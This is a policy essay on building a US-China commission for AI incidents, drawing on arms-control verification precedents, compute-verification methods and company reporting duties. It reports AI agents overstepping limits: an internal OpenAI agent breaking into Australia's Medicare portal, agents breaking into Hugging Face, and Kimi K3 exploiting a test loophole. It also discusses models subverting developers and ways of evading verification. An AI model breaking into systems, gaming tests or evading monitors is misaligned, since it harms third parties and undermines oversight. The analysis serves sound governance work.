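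Published summaries would help, and the BCC produced some. The U.S. Department of Defense's *New START BCC Plenary Statements* (2013) contains a text that the two delegations coordinated in Geneva that November, on how to copy a submarine missile's identification number onto its launcher. An AI commission could issue similar statements on what an incident notice must contain. Such statements are less promising for disputed incidents, because both sides must approve the wording and vague wording is the easiest to approve. START I's rule that recorded results are public by default is a better starting point than paragraph 8, though a party can avoid publicity by refusing to record a result. The commission could reduce that problem by publishing each year how many questions each side had raised and how many remained open. These counts would reveal no secrets, and they would still include a complaint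 that had made no progress for three years.

Confidential briefings suit evidence that no summary could include, such as how American agencies traced the intrusion. For SALT II, the Senate Intelligence Committee combined the two methods by giving senators a classified report and publishing brief findings. In an AI version, the government should also tell the committees which suspicions it had decided not to raise, which would close the gap that Glenn found. The arrangement would be lopsided because China's legislature does not supervise its government independently. Beijing might also expect leaks from Washington, but the Soviet Union accepted a similar imbalance.

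Delayed release mostly serves historians unless the delay is short. The CIA released 386 pages of secret SCC records from June 1974, catalogued as *US/USSR Standing Consultative Commission* (1974), almost 30 years later, when both treaties they concerned had ended. An AI model may be obsolete within a year or two, so a delay of perhaps three years could protect most of the information that matters and still let outsiders judge whether the commission was working. Some details, such as an unrepaired flaw in widely used software, would need longer. Officials can release records faster when they have a reason to hurry. The Senate hearing of 25 September 1979 was public, with deletions, by 7 November, while the Senate was considering SALT II.

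The best arrangement would probably combine these, with private discussions, published results, fuller briefings for legislators and a fixed date for opening the minutes.

### When the incident is already public

In the 1970s the two governments controlled most of the evidence, and a newspaper could report on a Soviet silo only if an official leaked something. In the port case, the victim has the logs, and a privacy rule between two governments would not bind the victim or the companies involved. The victim may have to inform its insurers and the people whose data it lost, and a security firm it hires may want to publish its analysis. The Chinese company might put out its own account before Beijing has decided what to say.

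The commission could still keep the governments' answers private. The logs would show what the agent did, but the American commissioner is asking what Chinese officials knew and when. An official is more likely to answer that honestly if the answer will not appear on the news. Beijing could then publicly order its companies to report incidents within a day, without conceding that it had broken the old rule. The United States did much the same with its shelters.

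Privacy would matter more for incidents that nobody outside has noticed. If a Chinese developer catches an agent and shuts it down before it breaks into a foreign network, there is no victim to publicize the incident. Beijing would have little reason to report such a near miss if Washington was going to make it public, although the warning might help American companies stop the same thing from happening to them.

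Public incidents would also put the commissioners under pressure to comment before they had the facts. They could agree in advance to issue a short statement confirming that one side had raised the incident and giving the date by which the other would reply. Legislators could hold both governments to that statement while the commissioners talked. This would go further than the SCC did, since its regulations set no deadline for a reply.

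## How could AI data be shared without exposing secrets?

The SCC's privacy rule kept its business from outsiders but not from the other side. Such a rule would help even less with AI data, because the people most eager to see a Chinese chip count or the results of an American hacking test would be on the other side. Each side would want to hand over only what the other needs to judge compliance. Negotiators have worked out ways to do this for missiles, chemical plants and plutonium. Computer scientists have been developing similar methods for AI since 2023, but few have got beyond papers and laboratory tests.

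### What the parties would need to declare

A limit on training compute needs the most data: how many AI chips each side has, where they are, and how much compute each large training run used. A duty to test models before release adds the test results. The parties would also have to decide which chips to count. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) considers only AI accelerators, the specialised chips in data centres, and leaves out consumer graphics cards.

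The parties could rank this data by sensitivity using the approach of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention. OPCW guidance (2008) rates information by how much its disclosure could harm a state or company and how much it could benefit someone else. The table applies those two tests to AI.

| Data | What it helps to check | Cost of a leak | Less revealing form |
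|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | Whether a side has the capacity to exceed the limit | Reveals total capacity and, for China, how many chips got past US export controls | Totals by chip type, without owners |
| Site locations | Whether the inventory is complete | Gives a rival targets for sabotage, hacking or sanctions | A sealed list, opened one site at a time |
| Compute per training run | Whether a run exceeded the limit | Reveals how efficiently a developer trains its models | "Above" or "below" the limit |
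| Test results | Whether the model passed | Reveals what the model could do in an attack and where its safeguards fail | Pass or fail on an agreed test |

The compute figure can itself reveal a secret. If a Chinese developer matched an American model with a fifth of the compute, American companies would learn from that number alone that a more efficient method exists.

Neither side would have to hand over weights or source code. The commissioners need certain facts about a model, and a computer may have to read the weights to establish them, but the officials do not. Keeping the weights from a rival matters more than withholding missile test data did, because anyone with a copy of the weights has the model itself, while a recording of a test flight doesn't provide a missile. At two bytes per weight, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized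 drive.

### Missile telemetry under New START

During a test flight, a missile broadcasts telemetry, including its acceleration, its temperatures and when its stages separate. Under START I, the United States and Russia exchanged recordings of this data from all their flight tests because they needed it to check the treaty's limits. New START had no limits that required telemetry to check. According to the State Department fact sheet *New START Treaty and Telemetry* (Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation, 2010), the two sides still exchanged it for up to five launches a year, for the sake of openness.

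Under the treaty's telemetry annex, which the Defense Department publishes, a party could not encrypt the signal from a launch whose data it might share, and it notified the other party beforehand of the radio frequencies it would use. It could encrypt the signal from any other launch. Early the next year the BCC agreed on how many launches to cover, and each side chose which of its own to share. Within 60 days both sides handed over their recordings at the same time, with notes explaining how to decode each measurement. If a recording was incomplete or unreadable, the recipient could complain, and the other side had to explain the fault or send a better copy.

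The recipient also needed a machine that could play the recording. The Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Agreement Number 1* (2012) set out how each side would demonstrate its equipment to the other. A later agreement let the Russians buy an American playback device from a firm in Maryland and the Americans buy a Russian one from St Petersburg.

The most useful precedent for AI is the limit negotiators set on which flight data to share. Under a second agreement of February 2012, the recording ran from the ignition of the first stage to the command that separated the mechanism carrying the warheads. The annex excluded everything broadcast by the warheads' re-entry vehicles. Each side could study the other's rocket without learning about its payload. The parties to an AI agreement could similarly share the dates of a training run and the amount of compute it used, but withhold the training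 data and methods.

The system worked on a very small scale. Defense Department records show that the commissioners decided every year from 2012 to 2019 to exchange data on one launch per side, even after Russia annexed Crimea. But each side chose which of its own launches to share data on, and neither needed the data to verify the treaty. The exchange is therefore good evidence that rivals can agree on file formats and deadlines, but much weaker evidence that they would share data that could prove a breach.

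### Managed access to chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with the harder case, in which one state suspects another and the suspected state has unrelated secrets at the site. A member can request a "challenge inspection" of a place on another member's territory. The host must let inspectors in, but it negotiates the terms with them under an arrangement called managed access.

The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets out the steps of a challenge inspection. The host learns the location at least 12 hours before the team arrives in the country. Within 12 hours of the team's arrival, it must start recording every vehicle that leaves the site, and it has up to 108 hours from arrival to provide access. In the meantime, it may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit the analysis of samples to whether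 listed chemicals are present, and it may have the inspectors choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of seeing them all. In return, it must make "every reasonable effort" to show by other means that whatever it has hidden is innocent, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look in from the doorway.

These rules would suit counting the chips in a data centre. The host could turn off the screens and let the inspectors open 20 racks of their choice. Removing ten thousand chips unnoticed in the four and a half days before access would be difficult while someone was logging the trucks. But the inspection would reveal almost nothing about what the chips had been doing, because the evidence would be on computers that the host had logged off, and the host would have had ample time to delete files.

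The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* sets out the convention's rules for handling information after an inspection. Inspectors may request only what they need, and their reports may contain only facts relevant to compliance. Photographs and plans can stay locked up at the plant. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. The director-general must investigate suspected leaks and can waive an offender's immunity from prosecution.

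These secrecy rules would be hard to apply in an SCC-type commission. OPCW inspectors work for the organisation and may not pass what they learn to any government. The team for a challenge inspection may not include citizens of either the accusing or the accused country, though the accuser can name an observer. An American inspector in a Chinese data centre would be there to report to Washington, so the parties could copy the covers and the random selection but could not count on inspectors to keep what they saw from their governments.

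OPCW staff routinely apply the confidentiality rules at chemical plants. But no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so experience with the full procedure comes from exercises.

### Yes-or-no answers about plutonium

In 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative to let the agency monitor plutonium from dismantled weapons while it was still in secret shapes. Shea, who ran the IAEA's side of the project, writes in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the experts first looked for an instrument that inspectors could use freely because it couldn't pick up secrets. They found none, so they put sensitive instruments behind an "information barrier", which passed only an agreed answer to the inspector.

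*Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes a way to check plutonium without showing inspectors the secret measurements. An operator puts a closed container into a shielded chamber, where detectors measure its neutrons and gamma rays. A simple computer uses the readings to check three agreed attributes: whether plutonium is present, whether there is less than one-tenth as much plutonium-240 as plutonium-239 (a mark of weapons-grade material), and whether the mass is above an agreed minimum. The inspector sees only a yes or a no. The computer has no hard drive and keeps the readings in memory that goes blank when it loses power. If someone opens the cabinet during a secret measurement, a separate circuit cuts the power, which erases the readings.

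Hiding the readings makes the result harder to trust, because a dishonest host could build a machine that always displays a yes. The designers therefore gave the system an open mode, in which inspectors could measure unclassified plutonium and see all the raw data. The detectors received no signal showing which mode was on, so they should have behaved the same way in both. This only partly reassured inspectors, because the unclassified samples might be quite unlike the secret ones. The early prototypes also developed intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode, when the engineers had no diagnostic data to help find them.

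American experts built and demonstrated two prototypes, in 1999 and 2000, and scientists demonstrated another in 2009. None went into service. By November 2001 the governments were close to a model agreement, but the new Bush and Putin administrations were less interested, and the initiative ended in 2002. Its working group reported finding no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from carrying out the verification.

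New START inspectors used a simpler version of the idea in the field. They carried neutron detectors, and a 2017 agreement in the Bilateral Consultative Commission allowed the host to have any detector removed from the country if it proved able to measure another kind of radiation.

### From Shavit's proposal to six layers

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out one of the first detailed plans for applying this kind of verification to AI training. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights held in its memory. The developer would keep a transcript of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate copies of the weights. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and ask the developer to match each snapshot to a transcript. The two sides would then check together that retraining from the transcript would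 have produced that snapshot. Governments would track chips from the factory so that nobody could stockpile them secretly. Shavit presented this as a high-level design with unsolved problems, and noted that hundreds of thousands of chips already sold might lack the necessary security features.

Two large studies followed in July 2025. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that had not yet gone through peer review, divide the task into checking the computing that a state declares and making sure that there is no large-scale computing it has left out. They propose six layers of evidence:

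- security features inside the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and similar signals
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Each layer could in principle verify compliance alone, so a state would have to defeat all six to cheat. The last three need little new technology, but Baker and colleagues expect that a state could get around the first three until researchers make substantial progress. The scheme covers only activity that uses thousands of advanced chips for months, so smaller projects could escape it.

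The other study, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), examines five families of possible agreement. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which published it, describes the ideal as showing one party that another is following the rules while both keep their most important secrets. According to IAPS's notice of the same title, the report deliberately makes pessimistic technical and political assumptions. That is sensible for an agreement between rivals, since a method that works only when both sides cooperate would fail when they most needed it.

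### A worked example of a commitment

Shavit's transcript check depends on cryptographic hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code. With a common one called SHA-256, the word "hello" gives a 64-character code beginning 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives one beginning 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to reconstruct a large file from its code or to find a second file with the same code. A developer can therefore hand over the code today, keep the file, and later prove that the file has not changed. This is called a commitment. (A short entry, such as a chip count, needs a long random number added before hashing. Otherwise the other side could hash every plausible count until one matched.)

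Suppose a Chinese developer declares a training run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP under an agreement with a limit of 10²⁴. It divides the run into 1,000 equal segments and saves the weights at the start and end of each. It then hashes each saved set of weights and the data and settings for each segment. Beijing gives the American commissioner the declared total and the list of about 2,000 hashes, which is small enough to email.

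The American side picks 30 segments at random only after the declaration. In a secure building in China, the developer loads the files for those segments onto a computer that both sides have inspected. The computer hashes the files and compares the codes with the list, which exposes any file the developer has altered since the declaration. It then repeats each segment from the starting weights, counts the operations, and compares the result with the recorded final weights. The American inspector sees only how many of the 30 segments matched.

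If the developer had falsified 100 of the 1,000 segments, the chance that all 30 checks would miss them is roughly

0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04

so the Americans would catch the deception about 96 per cent of the time. The checks would take 3 per cent of the compute of the original run. A hundred H200 chips running at 40 per cent of their top speed could finish in a little over four days.

If the developer falsifies only one segment, however, 30 random checks would have only a 3 per cent chance of finding it. That segment could hide a long stretch of undeclared training, recorded as a single unexplained jump in the weights. To counter this, checkers can always include the segments in which the weights changed most. A developer might then design data that makes a false segment look reproducible, and Baker and colleagues list detecting such tricks among the open research problems.

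Repeating a segment also won't give exactly the same numbers, because chips round their arithmetic in slightly different ways. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) handles this by using hashes to check stored files and a numerical tolerance to check recomputed results. The method lets a customer verify the work of a commercial AI provider. Rival governments would need to negotiate the tolerance carefully, because loosening it to avoid false alarms also leaves more room for cheating.

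A commitment also doesn't account for chips that the developer used for something else. Power readings could help, and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements from an H200 chip that include training hidden among declared work. But in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested older A100 chips and found that, in the worst case, power readings alone could not rule out hidden computing larger than the machine's whole declared capacity. When they assumed that the checker could also repeat the declared work, and that the cheat faced other restrictions, the hidden computing that could not be ruled out fell to about 6 per cent of that capacity. The components of a commitment check exist, and researchers have tested some of them, but no two governments have used such a check to verify a large training run.

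### Attestation by secure chips

Repeating even part of a large run is slow, but some chips can already certify, to a degree, what they have done, through a process called attestation. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. When the chip starts up, it hashes the software loaded onto it and uses the key to sign the result. Anyone with the manufacturer's public certificate can check the signature and confirm which program the chip loaded, without seeing the data. An AI agreement could require developers to use a training program that counts operations and signs the total.

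Companies already sell a version of this for running finished models. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that runs a language model in a protected part of a server and lets outsiders verify which versions of the model and its software Microsoft has approved. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that attestation of AI training still needs research before governments could rely on it in a treaty. According to that paper, Nvidia's H100 is the most relevant existing chip because the protected area is on the AI chip itself.

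The signature is only as trustworthy as the company that made the key. A bank that rents a server from Microsoft can trust Nvidia, but China would be relying on a company subject to American law, and the United States would have the same objection to Huawei's chips. The host also keeps the chips in its own building, where its engineers can spend months trying to extract the key. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among this layer's severe security problems and warn that states might have to replace insecure chips.

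*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording fingerprints of the data that enters and leaves a group of chips. This is meant to avoid the supplier problem, because it does not require a processor that both sides trust. The fingerprints would be raw evidence for later checks. Like the other methods, this one would not reveal a cluster that its owner had never declared.

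### Testing in a joint facility

Someone has to run and test a model to find out whether it can help with a cyberattack, because neither a compute total nor a signature can show this. To allow testing without giving either side the weights, the parties could build a small computing centre that both had inspected and neither could enter alone. Baker and colleagues call this a trusted cluster and list building one as work still to be done.

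To run it, each side could buy ordinary servers on the open market and let the other choose at random which to install and which to take apart. (The BCC similarly required tamper-detection equipment to be a commercial model that both sides could buy.) The developer would bring its weights in encrypted form. With the outside network disconnected, the machines would check the weights against an earlier commitment, run the agreed tests and display a pass or fail for each. Technicians from both sides would then destroy the storage drives. The design is essentially that of the plutonium machine, applied to a language model.

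It would have the same weakness, because an inspector who sees only "fail" on a hacking task cannot tell whether the model lacked the skill or a faulty tool prevented it from trying. The remedy is also similar. Both sides could first run the whole test in the open on a published model whose abilities they already know. They would still have to agree on the questions. If American experts wrote the tasks on biological weapons, the questions might reveal what worries them, so they would want to encrypt the questions too.

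Governments have some interest in the underlying goal. According to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, the UN's Scientific Advisory Board wants ways to verify how developers trained a system, what it can do and whether they tested it properly. But a test centre shared by rival states is still only a proposal.

### Model theft and export controls

Technology can address most of the American fear that verification would help China steal models. In a commitment check or a joint test, the weights would stay in a building on the developer's own territory, and the other side would receive only codes and short answers. If the equipment could display only one yes or no per check, extracting the 140-gigabyte Llama model through that display would take more than a trillion checks. A thief would need another route, such as a bribed technician, a hidden transmitter or a flaw in the monitoring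 equipment. Those risks are real, and new equipment close to the weights adds to them, but they are familiar security problems that developers must manage with or without an agreement.

China fears that any site it declared would help American officials decide which companies to cut off from advanced chips. Technology can do less to address this fear. China could commit to a list of, say, 60 sites, reveal the total number of chips, and open only three entries that the Americans chose for inspection. If a satellite spotted another large data centre, Washington could ask China to prove that it was on the list. The other addresses would stay hidden for the time being, but the Americans would be less confident that the list was accurate. If six of the 60 entries were false, three visits would have only about a 28 per cent chance of catching one. More visits would raise the chance, but they would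 also reveal more addresses to American officials, and this could not be undone. Even the chip total would help those officials judge how well the export controls were working.

Washington could promise not to use declared data in decisions about export controls. Beijing would have trouble checking that promise, because American officials could always claim, sometimes truthfully, to have found a site by other means. It may work better to make declaring a site worthwhile. Shavit suggested that the two governments could agree on acceptable uses for export-controlled chips and verify that Chinese companies kept to them. Baker and colleagues argue that checking how buyers use chips could replace some country-wide bans, which would also bring American companies more revenue. A declared data centre might then keep receiving chips as long as it passed the checks. Beijing would still have little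 reason to list chips bought in breach of the controls, unless Washington first agreed not to penalise the companies that bought them.

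## What part would private AI developers play?

Most of the data in such an exchange would belong to companies. When Soviet officials complained about the shelters over Minuteman silos, the US Air Force could tell the American commissioner what the shelters were for, because it owned the silos. If a Chinese commissioner asked why an American AI agent had entered a network in Shanghai, the American commissioner would need logs held by a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and might know less than the company's engineers. A treaty binds only the states that sign it, so a government would have to get its companies to cooperate through law, contract or persuasion.

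### Soviet inspectors at a private plant

Arms control negotiators have had to deal with private companies before. The INF Treaty let each superpower keep inspectors permanently at the gate of one of the other's missile plants. The Americans went to Votkinsk, and the Soviets chose Plant No. 1 at Magna, Utah, where the Hercules Corporation had made rocket motors for the Pershing II missile until 1987. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the Magna plant was the only American defence plant that Soviet personnel ever inspected continuously.

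Hercules was still making other rocket motors there, and 400 to 500 vehicles passed through the fence each week. Soviet inspectors could watch every vehicle leave, but could inspect the cargo only if it was a missile stage or at least as big as the first stage of a Pershing II, about 3.7 metres long and one metre across.

The US government did much of the work of hosting the inspectors. Its On-Site Inspection Agency worked with Hercules to build a two-mile double fence and train all the plant's employees in the treaty and security. American escorts stayed with the inspectors "to make sure they do what they have to, but no more", as the agency's director put it. Hercules had no seat on the SVC. The American and Soviet team chiefs settled minor problems at weekly meetings in Utah. At Votkinsk, according to the Federation of American Scientists, harder questions went from the site to the two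 governments and then to the commissioners in Geneva.

The US government later extended this help to other plants. The Defense Department started a programme in 1990 to prepare defence facilities for foreign inspectors, and its members came to include the CIA, the FBI and the Commerce Department, according to *Defense Treaty Inspection Readiness Program* (1996). *preparing arms control treaty inspection* explains that ordinary security was not enough because fences and guards can't protect proprietary information from inspectors who have a right to enter.

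Magna is only a partial precedent. Hercules made missile parts for the US government, which gave Washington leverage that it lacks over a company with mostly private customers. The evidence at Magna was also easier to see, because rocket motors had to leave the plant by road. Evidence about an AI incident can be stored in a developer's logs, where nobody outside the company would come across it.

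### How chemical companies report

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer precedent for ordinary commercial firms. Each member state must designate a "national authority" to deal with the OPCW and pass laws that bind the companies on its territory. For example, a plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of phosgene a year must declare it, because phosgene is both an industrial chemical and a First World War poison gas. American companies send these declarations to the Commerce Department, and the US government passes the required information to the OPCW. A 1998 statute makes it unlawful not to report. When OPCW inspectors visit, American officials go with them. At military sites, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency provides the escorts, according to its *On-Site Inspection and Building Capacity Directorate*.

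An AI agreement could use the same reporting chain. A domestic law would require developers to report certain incidents to a named government office by a deadline. The office would check each report against the logs, remove trade secrets that the other government did not need, and decide whether the incident was serious enough to pass on. The commissioner would then notify the other government. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that both governments would need domestic reporting systems before they could agree on a threshold for notifying each other.

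The office would need staff who could understand the company's logs and the legal power to demand them. Otherwise it could only forward the company's own account. The office could hide an embarrassing incident by deciding it fell below the threshold, so legislators should receive a list of the incidents it did not pass on.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed the breach from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages.

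The intrusion happened on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after a review covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September the company emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff checked the inbox once a day and found the message the next afternoon. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, told Australia's signals intelligence agency and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute heard about it on 19 September.

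The news therefore took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the intrusion and at least another 29 to send the email, and the Australian government took the remaining nine days. OpenAI attributed its delay after discovery to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

If the portal had been Chinese, and the agreement's notification deadline ran from when a government learned of an intrusion, the United States would have remained in full compliance for as long as OpenAI did not tell the US government about it.

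A strict deadline for companies would have shortened the 29 days, but it could have lengthened the 54 days. If the deadline runs from when a company discovers an incident, the company has a reason not to look for incidents. A domestic law would therefore also need to require developers to keep their agents' logs and search them regularly. The nine days in Australia are easier to shorten, for example by having a duty officer answer the phone at night.

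Voluntary rules don't yet fill this gap. Six days after the email, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models. Another government would most want to hear about incidents that affect a third party. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* notes that these go on the framework's "Slow Track", where the company intends to publish a first notice "as soon as possible".

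Companies also have a legal reason to hesitate to report incidents. Australia's government ordered a review of whether the intrusion broke the law, so a developer that reports promptly may be giving prosecutors evidence against itself. Lawmakers could limit the use of incident reports in court, or punish late reporting much more heavily than the incident itself. The second option seems better, because the first would also protect reckless developers.

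### Reporting duties in the United States and China

Lee and Hedlin write in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no federal law specifically requires American AI companies to report safety incidents to the government. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September commits them to finding and fixing safety problems, but sets no deadlines and does not require reports to regulators. Several states have gone further.

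| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Who reports to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Frontier developers to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers to the state | 72 hours |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Bill in Congress | Developers of designated models to the Commerce Department | 7 days |
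| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill in Congress | Covered companies to the Department of Homeland Security | 15 days |
| China's cybersecurity incident measures | In force | Network operators to the authorities | 4 hours for serious incidents, or 1 hour for critical infrastructure |

Illinois has a frontier safety law too. The FRONTIER Act, another bill in Congress, would require developers to report safety incidents and federalise the laws of all three states (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. One of the bill's two sponsors is now rewriting it to expand incident reporting and override only weaker state laws (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

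The definitions of what developers must report matter more than the reporting deadlines. California's law mostly covers incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their developers in dangerous ways. The Medicare intrusion injured nobody, so OpenAI would probably not have had to report it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the AI Kill Switch Act excludes incidents during "structured testing" and covers only systems offered to third parties.

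The sponsors introduced that bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The break-in began during a test of an unreleased model, so the bill's wording might not cover a repeat. The Medicare agent was also an internal model in an internal evaluation. A better trigger for an incident channel would be the one Triolo suggested to VOA, an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country, whether or not during a test.

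China's reporting deadlines are much shorter, but its measures were written for hacked networks and apply to the operator of the harmed network. A Chinese developer whose agent broke into an American port might have no clear duty to report under them. Lee and Hedlin add that the Cyberspace Administration of China has recently demanded safety testing, traceable models and protection against loss of control.

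### What each government can find out

Beijing can demand far more from its companies. Rules from 2023 require providers of public generative AI services to explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors and give them technical help. The government has also sent officials into Chinese laboratories to discuss limiting the release of the most advanced models, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a Slovenian version of Lee and Hedlin's article.

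The US government's access to models and logs depends largely on developers' consent. An executive order of 2 June lets developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before they share it with other trusted partners, but the order rules out mandatory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. To get logs from an unwilling company, an official needs a statute, a subpoena or a court order, and the company can challenge it.

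Beijing may learn less about AI companies than its legal power suggests. Several ministries and agencies share supervision of the companies, and Delo reports that many of the best technical experts work at private institutes that cannot demand access to models or logs. Beijing might also keep what it learns to itself. In Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, the analyst Kendra Schaefer expects, based on China's handling of COVID-19, that the country would close itself off to outsiders after a major AI incident.

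American officials have weaker powers, but companies, legislators and the press make more information public. Outsiders can sometimes find problems in Chinese models too. Frontier Security, an American firm, reported that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had exploited a loophole in its test environment, according to The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026).

A promise to share whatever each government knows would therefore work badly. Washington could truthfully say it knew nothing, while Beijing could know a great deal and deny it. A better promise would be for each side to keep a domestic reporting law in force, with an agreed trigger and deadline, and to share the law's text with the other side. As with a rule on military decisions, a commissioner could check compliance from documents, without seeing company logs.

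### Supplier, adviser or participant?

The smallest role for a company is to supply data through its own government, as chemical firms do. This keeps the commission between states but can slow technical discussions. If the Chinese side asks why an AI agent ignored an instruction to stop, the American commissioner may have to take the question home and come back with an answer weeks later.

Bringing company engineers as advisers would speed this up, and the old commissions' rules allowed outside experts. Industry also helped carry out the INF Treaty. Vladimir Sadovnikov, who directed the Votkinsk plant, was on the first Soviet planning delegation to Magna. A subsidiary of the American company Hughes Aircraft supplied up to 23 of the 30 inspectors at Votkinsk, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The company's inspectors ran the monitoring equipment, while government officers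 commanded the site and government specialists handled treaty matters.

Hughes had little to gain commercially from what its staff saw at Votkinsk, but an OpenAI engineer reading a Chinese incident report might learn how a competitor trains its agents. The engineer would also have an interest in how the delegation described OpenAI's own failures. Companies' engineers should therefore explain their employers' incidents and leave the room when the other side presents its data. Government staff or academics could advise on the rest.

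A company that took part as a participant would have its own seat and could raise questions or withhold its consent. The strongest argument for this is speed, since an engineer who finds a dangerous flaw could warn a foreign counterpart the same day, though companies can do that without a seat. The Korea Times column calls for direct channels between American and Chinese companies and researchers, which could run alongside the commission.

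The commissions worked by consensus, so a seat would also let a company block a decision about its own conduct. American companies have another conflict of interest. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology firms have used competition with China to argue for lighter regulation and more government contracts. Some of their executives no doubt believe the argument, but a company that makes it in Congress has little reason to help a commission show that China is complying. Chinese companies would find it hard to contradict Beijing in front of American officials. Companies should be legally required to supply data and should advise when a delegation invites them, but they should not have a seat.

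### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI promised to do the same. These evaluators could check a company's account of an incident before the company sent it to the government office.

OpenAI signed its first agreements on 16 November, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the evaluation, these groups can see unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to staff. Apollo is sending six people for four months, partly to examine whether models have tried to subvert their developers during internal use. A team like that might find an intrusion that the company had missed. Most of the delay in the Medicare case arose because an intrusion went unnoticed.

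The evaluators' reports would leave out some of what they saw. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI had promised. Some contracts between AI companies and evaluators also bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*.

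The evaluators' independence is also a problem. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, a part of the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic will pay for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) compares this kind of dependence with that of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing it and overlooked its fraud. Employees may also be wary of talking to evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three people in October, and two of them believe it was over how they had communicated with outside evaluators. The company disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*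 (2026).

Even a fully independent evaluator could not certify that a model is safe. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that test results are hard to apply outside the test setting (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Evaluators are better able to establish what a particular agent did on a particular day, which is closer to what a commissioner would ask.

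Evaluators' findings currently go to the company and, after redactions, to the public. Congress could require evaluators to send the unredacted version to the government office at the same time. The American commissioner could then compare it with the company's own account. The Chinese commissioner would still have to rely on the US government's description of the findings. The two companies' promises also do not cover any developer in China.

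## What can each state observe on its own?

The other country's commissioner would see company logs and evaluators' findings only after a government had decided what to pass on. The SCC's commissioners could not take the other delegation's word for much either, but they could compare it with what their own satellites and listening posts had picked up. Robert Buchheim told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee about a top secret history of every compliance question up to July 1979. Each American question in it began when US intelligence found that something questionable had happened, or might have, and analysts studied the finding before the commissioner took it to Geneva. The SCC had no inspectors and neither side had to volunteer information, so a violation that nobody had spotted from outside would rarely have reached the agenda.

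### The right to watch

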